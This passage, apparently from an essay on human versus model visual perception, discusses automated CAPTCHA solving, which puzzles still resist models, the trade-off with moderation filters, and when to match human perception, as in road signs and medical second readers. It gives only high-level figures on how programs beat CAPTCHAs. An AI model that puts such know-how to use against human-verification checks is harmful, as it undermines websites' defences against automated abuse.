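A program that succeeds 60% of the time will pass within three attempts 94% of the time if each attempt brings a new picture. The reconstruction adds only about 7 milliseconds. But the program's success depends on how the pictures were made. The network's accuracy on outlines fell to 5% on pictures from one other generator, so a website could gain some time by changing its generator.

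*COGNITION* (2025) points to puzzles that may last longer. Seven models solved CAPTCHAs that mainly require recognition at about the same cost and speed as people. When the researchers added tasks that require precise location and implicit counting, the best models' success rate fell from over 95% to zero. These puzzles rely on what models can't yet do rather than on how they see, so they will stop working if models learn to do it.

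Moderators want models to read words hidden in images, while CAPTCHA designers want models to miss them. Any improvement that lets a filter read hidden slurs also lets a program read hidden words in a CAPTCHA. Filtering seems the better reason to care about the gap between human and model perception, because illusion-based CAPTCHAs already fail against anyone who preprocesses the image.

### Where human perception is the right target

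Making models perceive like humans is sensible when the right answer is whatever people see, or are meant to see. This applies to content moderation, picture descriptions for blind users, and road signs, which are designed for human eyes. A model that reads a sign differently from every driver is wrong, even if the pixels support its reading.

Human perception is a poor target for a model when the correct answer doesn't depend on how people see. For example, a program that estimates the length of a crack in a bridge should match a ruler measurement and shouldn't copy the Müller-Lyer illusion. Some human-like biases, such as expecting objects in fog to move slowly, may still be useful, but developers should check against real measurements that they help.

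Medical images belong mostly in this group. A biopsy or the later course of the disease shows whether a mole was cancerous, and a doctor's impression is only evidence. A model that shares the doctor's blind spots also makes a weak second reader, as the table of coinciding errors suggests. A hospital might reasonably accept a slightly less accurate model if its mistakes fell on different patients than the doctor's. Suppose the doctor is wrong on 5% of scans. If the model is wrong on 7% and its errors are independent of the doctor's, both are wrong on 35 scans in 10,000. If the model is wrong on 5% but errs like another doctor, both are wrong on 229. But the doctor and the model would disagree on about 11% of scans in the first case and 5% in the second, and someone would have to settle each disagreement.
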